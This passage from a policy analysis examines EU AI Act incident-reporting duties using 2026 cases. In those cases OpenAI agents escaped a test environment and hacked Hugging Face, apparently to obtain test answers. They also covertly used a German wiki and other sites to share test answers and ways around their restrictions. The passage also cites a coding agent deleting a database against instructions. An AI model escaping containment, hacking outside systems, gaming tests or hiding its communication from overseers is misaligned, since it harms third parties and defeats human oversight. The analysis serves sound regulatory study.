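The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and according to the law firm act legal, the Commission says the same of reports made with its template. The firm compares this principle to the rules on data breaches, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

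The statement means that the AI Office shouldn't treat the act of reporting as a confession, but it can still use the report's contents. If the chatbot company writes that an obvious lie got past its safeguards, the AI Office can ask whether the company had reduced the risk of cyberattacks as Article 55 requires. Under the more specific disclaimer on the form for high-risk systems, submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or that it "caused or contributed to" the alleged incident.

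Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. The limit is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The 7 percent figure in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) is the limit for prohibited uses of AI and doesn't apply to breaches of Article 55.

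The Commission can also fine a company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. So a company that decides not to report an event may face a second, riskier decision if the AI Office later asks how many incidents it has had.

Lawsuits are a separate worry, because a statement in a voluntary code doesn't bind a court. The EU has no special liability law for AI, but victims can sue under general law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. New EU product liability rules, which cover software released after 9 December 2026, let a court order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case.

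Article 78 would not prevent such an order, because the company keeps its own copy of the report. The Code also requires it to keep the underlying documents for five years, long enough for many lawsuits to reach a court. A claimant's lawyer would most want to read the root cause analysis, which is also the part from which the AI Office can learn the most.

### How a company might decide on a borderline event

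Suppose a company thinks an event is probably not reportable. It estimates a 20 percent chance that the AI Office will find out if it stays silent and, in that case, a 25 percent chance of a €20 million fine. The expected cost of silence is €1 million. The company also fears that reporting would raise its chance of losing a €40 million lawsuit by five percentage points, an expected cost of €2 million. On these invented figures, silence is cheaper. If the AI Office were certain to find out, the expected fine would be €5 million, and reporting would be cheaper.

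The risk of discovery therefore probably influences companies more than the no-admission statement does. Companies that build on a provider's model can alert the AI Office through the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, though they have to identify themselves. People who work for or with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had broken into, as well as from AI companies' own disclosures.

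These incentives mainly encourage providers to report events that outsiders already know about. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may go to the authorities or the press, so the provider gains little by waiting. If the agent breaks out of a test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else, only the provider knows. The AI Office may then receive reports mostly on events it would have heard of anyway, and not learn of those known only to the provider.

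OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern only partly. It notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" rather narrowly. The Hugging Face break-in was the most serious of the three, but its victim could also speak for itself, so OpenAI's choice doesn't show which of these factors mattered more. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

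A company can also talk to the AI Office informally. This gives the regulator some warning without committing the company to updates every four weeks or to a root cause analysis, but it may not satisfy the regulator. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, states that the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

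A signatory that is unsure whether an event qualifies is better off filing the nine items and explaining its doubts in the report. It then has proof that it acted without undue delay, and the no-admission statement covers it. The AI Office could make this choice easier by adding the "non-reportable incident" option from the high-risk form to its template for models.

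## Two events of 2026 put through the tests

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face and, separately, filled a little-used German wiki with their own messages. Neither event killed anyone or caused a power grid to fail, so both are hard to fit into a definition based on four kinds of harm. Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the events.

### The breach of Hugging Face

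In July, agents in an internal OpenAI security test left their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, as Arnold and Llerena recount.

OpenAI also informed the AI Office. According to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public heard of them.

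### Scope: a test with two models

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that Arnold and Llerena describe as unreleased. They don't call GPT-5.6 Sol unreleased, so it was probably already on the market. Both were almost certainly advanced enough to count as models with systemic risk.

The argument that the Act doesn't cover testing is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Article 2(8) exempts testing only before release. The researchers had switched off some safeguards, but under the Code a version with fewer safeguards is still the same model. OpenAI could have until August 2027 to comply if GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same pre-training run as a model it released before August 2025. Whether the Act covers the unreleased model depends on whether that model shares a pre-training run with one already on the market.

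In much of the public debate, people have instead assumed that the whole test took place before release. According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

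The official's rule is sensible but hard to find in the Act, which has no exception for models that escape. It also fits poorly with the Commission's statement to Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". If that is right, the duties applied before the agents escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. He described the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market. The Commission would do better to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's release than on a theory about escapes.

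### Seriousness: no listed harm, but a break-in

Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Arnold and Llerena likewise found only limited monetary harm. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach, and the case may produce a fuller account of the damage.

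The point about fundamental rights is the least certain of the four. If the agents reached the personal data of Hugging Face's European customers, the event might involve a breach of data protection law. Even then, the assessment under the Commission's draft guidance would depend on whether the interference was on a "large scale", a term the guidance doesn't define.

The case for a duty to report therefore depends on the separate category of serious cybersecurity breaches, whose legal basis is open to challenge. A model that breaks into another company's systems fits that category well. The Code doesn't define "serious" here either, but the agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems and, according to the unsigned article, stayed there for roughly four days. This is much closer to a major intrusion than to a failed network scan.

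Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Their conclusion is compatible with Fischer and Presta's doubt if the duty came from the cybersecurity category rather than the four harms. A small change in the facts could then remove the duty:

- If the developer had not signed the Code, it would have had a stronger case in court against the cybersecurity category.
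- If only an unreleased model from a new pre-training run had taken part, the developer could rely on the exemption for testing.
- If staff had stopped the agents after they left the test environment but before they reached Hugging Face, the event would have been a near miss at most.
- If the agents had only opened a few unimportant files, the developer could have decided that the breach wasn't serious.

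Some of these changes are unrelated to danger. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack whether or not the developer had signed a voluntary code.

Arnold and Llerena argued in July that US state laws did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose the breach; they were not writing about the AI Act. They doubted that the event showed the materially greater risk of catastrophe that those laws require. They were also unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve their task. Deception is not a criterion in the EU definition, so this second doubt has no bearing on Article 55.

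### Cause, deadline and OECD class

Causation was the easiest step because OpenAI attributed the breach to its models. A weakness in the test environment may also have contributed, but an event can have more than one but-for cause. The draft guidance's limit to foreseeable misuse is unlikely to exclude the breach, because a company that tests whether its models can hack should expect hacking attempts.

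Causation is harder to establish because there were two models. If the unreleased model would have broken in on its own, GPT-5.6 Sol may not have been a but-for cause, which weakens the argument that a released model was involved. The words "in its concrete form" support that argument, since the attack would probably have gone differently without one of the models. The Code supports it more strongly, because a reasonable suspicion that GPT-5.6 Sol contributed is enough, though the minimum contribution is undefined.

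As a signatory to the Code, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learned that its models were involved. If it learned this from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the report was due on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. If an engineer had noticed something on 12 July, the report might have been due on 17 July, but the Code doesn't settle whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. It is unclear whether the private notice that the Commission official described contained everything an initial report needs. A late report would have had no immediate consequence, since the AI Office couldn't impose fines until 2 August.

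Under the OECD's definitions, the breach was an AI incident. Hugging Face lost time and money because of the agents' behaviour, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. It was probably not a serious AI incident, though the OECD sets no threshold for seriousness. A reviewer could also call it a serious AI hazard, because agents that can breach Hugging Face could plausibly breach a hospital. The OECD's reporting framework lets a submitter select both categories, which would describe the event better than either alone.

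### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and ways around their restrictions, according to *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Star.

The public learned of this months later. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had found the messages while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour, and gave their findings to Reuters. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI confirmed the event only after Reuters had reported it.

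| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | The agents write to the wiki |
| Late August | The researchers find the messages |
| 4 September | The researchers' findings become public |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the event and promises a framework for disclosing misbehaviour |
| 7 September | The Commission says it has received an incident report, but not when |
| 9 September | Researchers say the agents used more than ten other websites |

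*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, similar to cases it had already disclosed. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

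An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two events were unrelated and that the wiki would not have belonged in a report on the Hugging Face event. Measure 9.2 of the Code gives some reason to doubt the second claim, because it requires the final report on a serious incident to include connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. In both events, OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to tests and used outside websites in ways the company had not authorised. The Code doesn't specify how close a connection has to be, but the AI Office would have learned more about the Hugging Face event if it had known about the wiki.

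### Did OpenAI report the wiki?

News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* attributes the news to Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) also mentions a formal incident report. But on 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported only the Hugging Face breach.

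The outlets may have understood the same remarks differently. AFP quotes Regnier as saying "We have indeed received an incident report", which doesn't specify the incident. Euractiv links its claim to its own article about his warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box", a remark Reuters also quotes. The Commission already had a report on Hugging Face, so he could have meant that one. However, AFP presents his remarks as being about the wiki, and he added that the Commission was looking into it. OpenAI more likely than not sent something about the wiki, but it may not have been a formal report under Article 55.

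### The wiki under the tests

Coverage again depends on which models the agents used. If those models and all other versions from the same pre-training run had stayed off the market, OpenAI could rely on the exemption for testing. The Commission could answer that the agents had escaped, but it would then need to show an effect on the EU market. A German website is a clearer link to the EU than Hugging Face's customer list, but a dormant wiki may not be part of any market.

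The case for a duty to report fails mostly on seriousness. Hennis compares the event with each of the four harms and finds that only harm to property is arguable. The damage to the wiki falls far short of the draft guidance's test for property, although the 5 percent floor is hard to apply to a community site that may have no purchase price. An administrator could probably restore the original pages even if the messages buried them, and few people were using the site.

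The cybersecurity category doesn't fit well either. DseWiki accepts edits from anyone, so the agents could post there without breaking in. An owner might still regard 18,000 unwanted messages as an attack, because they can make a site useless. The Code doesn't define "cyberattack" precisely enough to exclude that view, but a breach normally means someone got past a protection.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests why a company might report anyway. OpenAI had just said that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would have seemed inconsistent with that. The Code's no-admission statement and the Commission's wish for proactive reports also made filing easier.

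On the current wording, Hennis is right that OpenAI probably did not owe a report. The best argument that it did is based on the purpose of the rules. Regnier described recent events as losses of control, and loss of control is one of the risks that every signatory must assess. Agents that share ways around their restrictions could make later incidents more likely. But this supports treating the wiki as a near miss, which signatories need not report separately. Hennis also points out that the Code suggests monitoring public forums for patterns of use, a method that could have revealed the event.

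Causation is again easy to establish for the messages, because OpenAI confirmed that its agents wrote them, but the messages caused no serious harm.

The deadline depends on how one classifies the event, and there was none if it was neither a serious cybersecurity breach nor a serious harm. If OpenAI learned of the messages on 21 August, two weeks before the public did, a report on a cybersecurity breach was due by 26 August and a report on property damage by 5 September. If OpenAI already knew in July, both deadlines passed before the researchers had found anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies the filing date as the one detail that determines whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", and the Commission did not disclose that date.

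The OECD would probably class the wiki case as an AI incident, because its definition sets no minimum amount of harm and somebody has to clean up the site. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also classes it as an incident, on the ground that the agents' malfunction and misuse directly led to harm. But the entry combines the wiki case with the Hugging Face breach, so it can't be used to judge either one separately. It also counts them as a single incident, although OpenAI describes them as unrelated.

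The other websites make it even harder to count incidents. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that the agents used more than ten sites for unapproved communication. Under the OECD's definition, a "series of events" can be a single incident. The AI Act doesn't specify whether minor damage to twelve sites is one larger incident or twelve small ones. Treating the sites as one incident would strengthen the case for serious harm to property, but probably not enough to establish it.

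### What the Commission did next

The Commission had been in contact with both companies since at least July, but it was slow to ask formal questions. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, to more than 30 AI providers, according to a headline that Soares cites. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

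On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents from the summer. OpenAI's was the Hugging Face breach. In Anthropic's, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. That would fit the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches in much the same way as the Hugging Face breach, provided that the access was serious and the model or a closely related one was on the market.

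It is not entirely clear whether the two companies had received special questions by then. Virkkunen publicly described the requests as covering security, external evaluation and monitoring, which matches the general requests from August, and she named no company. But Euronews linked the requests to the two incidents and to the AI Office's dissatisfaction with what the companies had already provided.

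In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. His summary refers only to "recent safety incidents", but the questions presumably cover Anthropic's access to the three organisations, since the Commission was already examining it.

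The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups ask the Commission to go beyond requests for information and use its other powers, including model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. GovAI identifies a weakness in the EU rules, which don't require an independent investigation after an incident. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was therefore limited and voluntary.

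The November questions would help the Commission even if OpenAI owed no report on the wiki. A company can decide for itself that an event is not a serious incident and say nothing, but it cannot ignore a formal request. But the Commission has to know enough about an event to ask. Independent researchers found the wiki before OpenAI said anything publicly, and the Scientific Panel has warned that many other incidents may go unreported.

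### What two cases can show

The Act's definition covers only the harm that agents cause, so it is weakest in cases like these two, where the main concern was that a developer had lost control of its agents. The Hugging Face breach probably qualifies because the Commission and the Code added a category that is not in Article 3(49). The wiki doesn't fit that category, so it probably falls outside the rules, although the Commission clearly wanted to know about it.

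Each undefined criterion mattered to a different degree in the two cases:

| Step | What the rules leave undefined | Effect on Hugging Face | Effect on the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether an escape ends the exemption for testing | Matters mainly for the unreleased model | Could decide coverage if all the models were unreleased |
| Seriousness | When a cybersecurity breach is serious | Could decide the case | Matters only if unwanted posts count as an attack |
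| Seriousness | How to value damage to data | Small, unless the damage was larger than reported | Affects the only arguable harm among the four |
| Causation | How much one of several models must contribute | Could weaken the link to the released model | None, as long as the harm is not serious |
| Deadline | Whose knowledge starts the count | Could move the deadline by days | Could move it by weeks, if there was a deadline |
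| OECD class | When an incident is serious | Could raise the event to a serious incident | Probably none |

If the AI Office published a test for serious cybersecurity breaches, companies would know what to do after another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But the test would not cover one like the wiki incident unless it also included loss of control without a break-in.

Two events are weak evidence of how well companies comply in general. Both came from one developer, which had signed the Code, and both became public partly because someone outside the company noticed them. They don't show how many incidents companies have discovered and kept to themselves, or how a developer that hasn't signed would behave. Neither event tests the rules on deaths, discrimination or environmental damage.

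Causation looks easier to establish in these cases than it often will be, because OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible. It was less clear in a May event at RubyGems, an online software registry. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI accepted that its agents had used the site but described their tasks as harmless. Euractiv reports that OpenAI could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Regulators would therefore need to establish what the agents did before they could judge whether the event was a "serious" cybersecurity breach.

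OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. Soares says the Act required one, but the known facts don't establish that. Still, the four-day freeze on registrations affected more people than the messages on a dormant wiki. If OpenAI did report the wiki, it reported the less harmful of the two events, so its choices are a poor guide to the legal threshold.

Two other incidents raise issues that the Hugging Face and wiki incidents don't. Fischer and Presta write that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI waited a month before emailing the government at a general inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Because the harm occurred in Australia, OpenAI would have to report it in the EU only if Article 55 covers events abroad. In the other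 incident, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google took almost two months to tell the public. The AI Office would also need to know when the laboratory told Google, because the reporting period starts when the provider learns of the incident.

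## What a common taxonomy would need to cover

The OECD's monitor counted the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki as one incident, while OpenAI described them as two unrelated events. A common taxonomy, a fixed set of categories and fields for describing incidents, would make such records comparable. Its fields should cover enough facts for a regulator in any country to tell how its own law classifies an event.

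In a paper for the research centre CSET, Dixon and Frase (2025) compared AI incident databases and frameworks and found that none had all the components they considered important. Their own list, in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, also borrows from reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It covers harm, causes, technical data, context and the response to the incident, but has no discovery date and no rule for counting repeated harms.

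Wei and Heim classify reporting systems rather than incidents, using seven dimensions: the system's policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far a risk has turned into harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. Most of these don't belong in a record of a single incident, but the policy goal affects which fields the record needs. A system meant for learning needs detail about causes, while one meant to hold companies to account needs dates and the name of whoever was responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems in other industries pursue both goals, because companies report less openly to a body that can fine them. The AI Office can also fine the companies that report to it.

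### Actual harm and potential harm

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 public records about AI agents, with a separate field for whether harm occurred. It uses two cases from 2025 to explain why the field is needed. In July, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

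Without that field, a count of incidents would largely reflect how much security researchers publish. In the catalogue, 285 records came from reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved actual harm. The other 202 records describe real attacks, or failures that had no attacker, and 179 of those involved actual harm.

A common taxonomy needs a separate category for near misses. The OECD classes them as hazards, but Dixon and Frase distinguish the two because a near miss is an event, while a hazard is a condition. They would make near misses reportable and leave hazards to voluntary reports. In healthcare, near misses often make up most of the reports, and they can show what prevented the harm. That information is hard to find if incidents are recorded only as "harm" or "no harm".

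### Type of harm and severity

The severity field in the OECD framework combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was, so its values can't be sorted from least to most severe. For example, a fault that could black out a region is a serious hazard and a bruised arm is an incident, but the field doesn't show which ranks higher.

A common taxonomy would also need separate fields for type of harm and severity. A scale that mixes the two, as the OECD monitor's older one did, can't rank harms other than death and injury. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database, and rates each of 13 categories of harm separately on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

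A common taxonomy needs a broad enough list of harm types. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation to an original ten. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, show what happens when a type is missing. They tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. Two of them, psychological harm from chatbots and mass non-consensual sexual deepfakes, reached level 3 in several categories but level 4, the threshold for severe harm, in none, because the descriptions of the levels didn't fit distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Both still met the criteria for escalation after the researchers grouped many small harms into one, so the outcome seems to have depended more on judgement than on the scale.

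### A severity scale with stated anchors

Reporters will interpret "serious" differently unless the severity scale gives figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the best-known scale that does so, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7.

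INES is usable because engineers can measure a radiation dose or estimate how much material escaped, and a detailed manual explains how to turn the result into a level. Ratings can also change. Japan raised Fukushima's rating from 5 to 7 a month after the accident, when it had better estimates of the release.

INES also rates events that hurt nobody, by counting how many layers of protection were left. The 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radiation, but it was rated level 3 because it disabled so many safety systems. A similar criterion would suit an AI agent that escapes from a test, since the number of remaining barriers is a better measure of the danger than the damage done. But a nuclear plant's layers are designed and documented, whereas the safeguards around a model overlap and developers have no agreed way of counting them. Harms such as discrimination and delusions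 also have no unit comparable to a radiation dose.

Cybersecurity has a different kind of scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System uses a calculator to give each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Dixon and Frase cite it as an example of consistent scoring but leave a scale for AI incidents to later work. They do list seven factors for one:

- whether the harm can be remedied;
- how acutely it affected people;
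- whether it fell disproportionately on one group;
- how many people it affected;
- how long it lasted;
- how often it occurred;
- whether people could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output.

Setting the thresholds for each factor is harder than choosing the factors. The top level in a scale by MIT FutureTech begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A five-level scale that reaches that high leaves few levels for the incidents that companies will actually report. California's thresholds for catastrophic harm have the same weakness. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below them. They prefer the thresholds that EU financial firms use under DORA, which include 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, 24 hours of disruption, effects in two member states and €100,000 in losses.

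A scale for incident reports could combine figures of that size with INES's steps of ten. The values below are only an illustration:

| Level | Deaths | Hospital stays | Other people affected | Cost | Essential service interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Under 100 | Under €100,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | None | 1–9 | 100–999 | From €100,000 | From 1 hour |
| 3 | 1–9 | 10–99 | 1,000–9,999 | From €1 million | From 1 day |
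| 4 | 10–99 | 100–999 | 10,000–99,999 | From €10 million | From 10 days |
| 5 | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 100,000 or more | From €100 million | From 100 days |

Reversibility works better as a separate field that records the expected recovery time. A 36-hour blackout and the permanent loss of a small archive are bad in different ways, and EU law treats them differently.

A common taxonomy should record a separate level for each column. A combined score would require governments to agree on how many euros of damage are equivalent to a death, which is unlikely. Averaging the levels would also be misleading. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats MIT's ratings as ordinal, so level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level where several harms were possible. That rule is simple, but it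 would give the deepfakes a 3, the same as an incident that reached level 3 in only one category.

### How far reviewers agree

A scale is of little use if two people assign different levels to the same incident. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used only the reports in the database and followed the instructions MIT had given its language models.

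The reviewers rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident. Their agreement was 0.31 on a weighted kappa, which is usually interpreted as "fair". On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and ratings that are close together get more credit than ratings that are far apart. Agreement on the EU AI Act's risk tiers, such as "high-risk", was 0.56, which is usually interpreted as "moderate". With only ten incidents, the figure for the risk tiers could easily change if a reviewer reclassified one or two of them.

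MIT also tested eight language models against the answers that the reviewers settled on after discussion. On the EU risk tiers, four of the models did worse than chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five taxonomies in the pilot. But MIT refined the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. For severity, the human reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, which is a low standard to match.

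Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 of their records, but they report no agreement figures because the checker could see the existing labels. Other databases would do well to be as honest about the limits of their checks.

Some of the disagreement in the pilot probably came from facts missing from the reports. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy, and finds data on tangible harm more consistent because people can observe it. A reporting form should therefore collect the number of deaths and nights in hospital, and a formula should use them to set the severity level. For intangible harms, reviewers would still need worked examples, and their ratings would remain less reliable.

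### Model, system and stage of the lifecycle

A common incident record needs to identify both the product and the model it is built on, with the provider of each. If reports on one biased model name only the recruitment tools built on it, an authority sees small problems in many products and can miss the model they share. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's form for high-risk systems identifies the product, for instance by its number in the EU database. The Code's list for model providers includes the model but not the product. The paper's template lets a reporter repeat the product, model and provider fields for every system that contributed to the incident.

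The record should also show, for each model involved, whether it was in training, in testing, in internal use or on the market, because the AI Act exempts some activity before release. In the Hugging Face breach, one model was probably on the market and the other was not, so a single entry for the whole incident would have hidden the main legal question.

### Accident, misuse or unintended behaviour

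The record should distinguish accidents, misuse and unintended model behaviour, which the OECD fails to do when it combines overreliance and deliberate misuse in a single answer. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fraud is addressed by closing the user's account, but an agent that ignores its instructions needs a different model or tighter controls.

Kumar and colleagues record who or what acted. The AI agent acted in 380 of their records, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. The other two describe only what researchers got a system to do in a test. A separate field shows whether an attacker was involved, and in 92 records a system failed without one. Kumar and colleagues then examined InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involved an attacker, so a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested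 for failures like those 92.

Reporters won't always agree on what happened, so the form should let them select several answers and mark an answer as disputed. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as disputed. The share of agent actions that caused real harm ranges from 27 to 42 percent, depending on how one resolves those records.

### Strength of the causal evidence

If a database records a company's reasonable suspicion as fact, it will overstate what AI has done, and companies will hesitate to report early. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database already labels technical causes as "known" or "potential".

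The international forum of medical device regulators, the IMDRF, maintains separate lists of codes for what went wrong with a device, what happened to the patient, how the manufacturer investigated, what it found and what it concluded. A manufacturer can therefore code a patient's injury on the first day and the cause months later. The lists are usable because regulators in the EU, the United States and elsewhere share them, each list runs from general to specific terms, and the forum revises them regularly.

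The comparison with AI is limited because AI failures can be harder to examine. A manufacturer can often take back a broken pump and test it, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. When a user develops delusions over months of conversation, there may be no single faulty answer to find.

For AI, four values would probably be enough: suspected, likely, established and ruled out. Each harm needs its own value, since the evidence may be strong for an injury but weak for a death. MIT's data comes close to this by rating harms as direct, indirect or inferred, but these labels mix how the AI led to the harm (direct or indirect) with how the reviewer knows (inferred).

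### Dates

The record needs the dates of the event, its discovery and the report so that a regulator can check deadlines. The template by Sidhu and colleagues includes all three and lets reporters mark the event and discovery dates as known, estimated or unknown. For a model provider, the discovery date should be the day it connected the harm to its model, because the Code's deadlines run from that day.

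The gap between an event and its discovery is also useful to record, because a long gap suggests poor monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

An incident's end date in the Commission's form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returns to normal functioning, but a patient may stay in hospital for weeks after that. Recording both dates would solve the problem with little extra work.

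### One incident or many

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries described 2 harmful conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. The increase was therefore sixfold when measured by entries, but more than five-thousandfold when measured by estimated conversations. Nearly all of the increase in conversations came from two entries that summarised whole groups of cases.

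Existing databases and rules handle repeated incidents in different ways. Kumar and colleagues create one record per event, attack campaign or vulnerability, and merging duplicates reduced their 602 candidates to 487 records. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AI Incident Database calls an event a "variant" if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. DORA requires financial firms to add up incidents with the same root cause. Sidhu and colleagues list how to handle repeated incidents as an open problem.

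The most practical rule for counting incidents is to keep one record per cause, with separate fields for the number of people harmed, the number of places affected and the identifiers of related reports. Anyone who prefers to count victims or places can then use the same records. The rule fails when the cause is still unknown, so authorities must be able to merge and split records later without losing the originals.

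Incident forms don't suit harms that have no beginning or end, which Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions. Their main example is the psychological effect of chatbots on a small share of a very large number of users. The researchers suggest copying banks, which tolerate a certain level of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. A chatbot company would regularly report the rate of harm and explain any unusual rise.

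Calculating such rates requires data on use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful responses in conversations about self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The conversations themselves rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from 60 to about 33 percent. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but it shows that the number of harmful responses can rise while their rate falls.

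### A worked example

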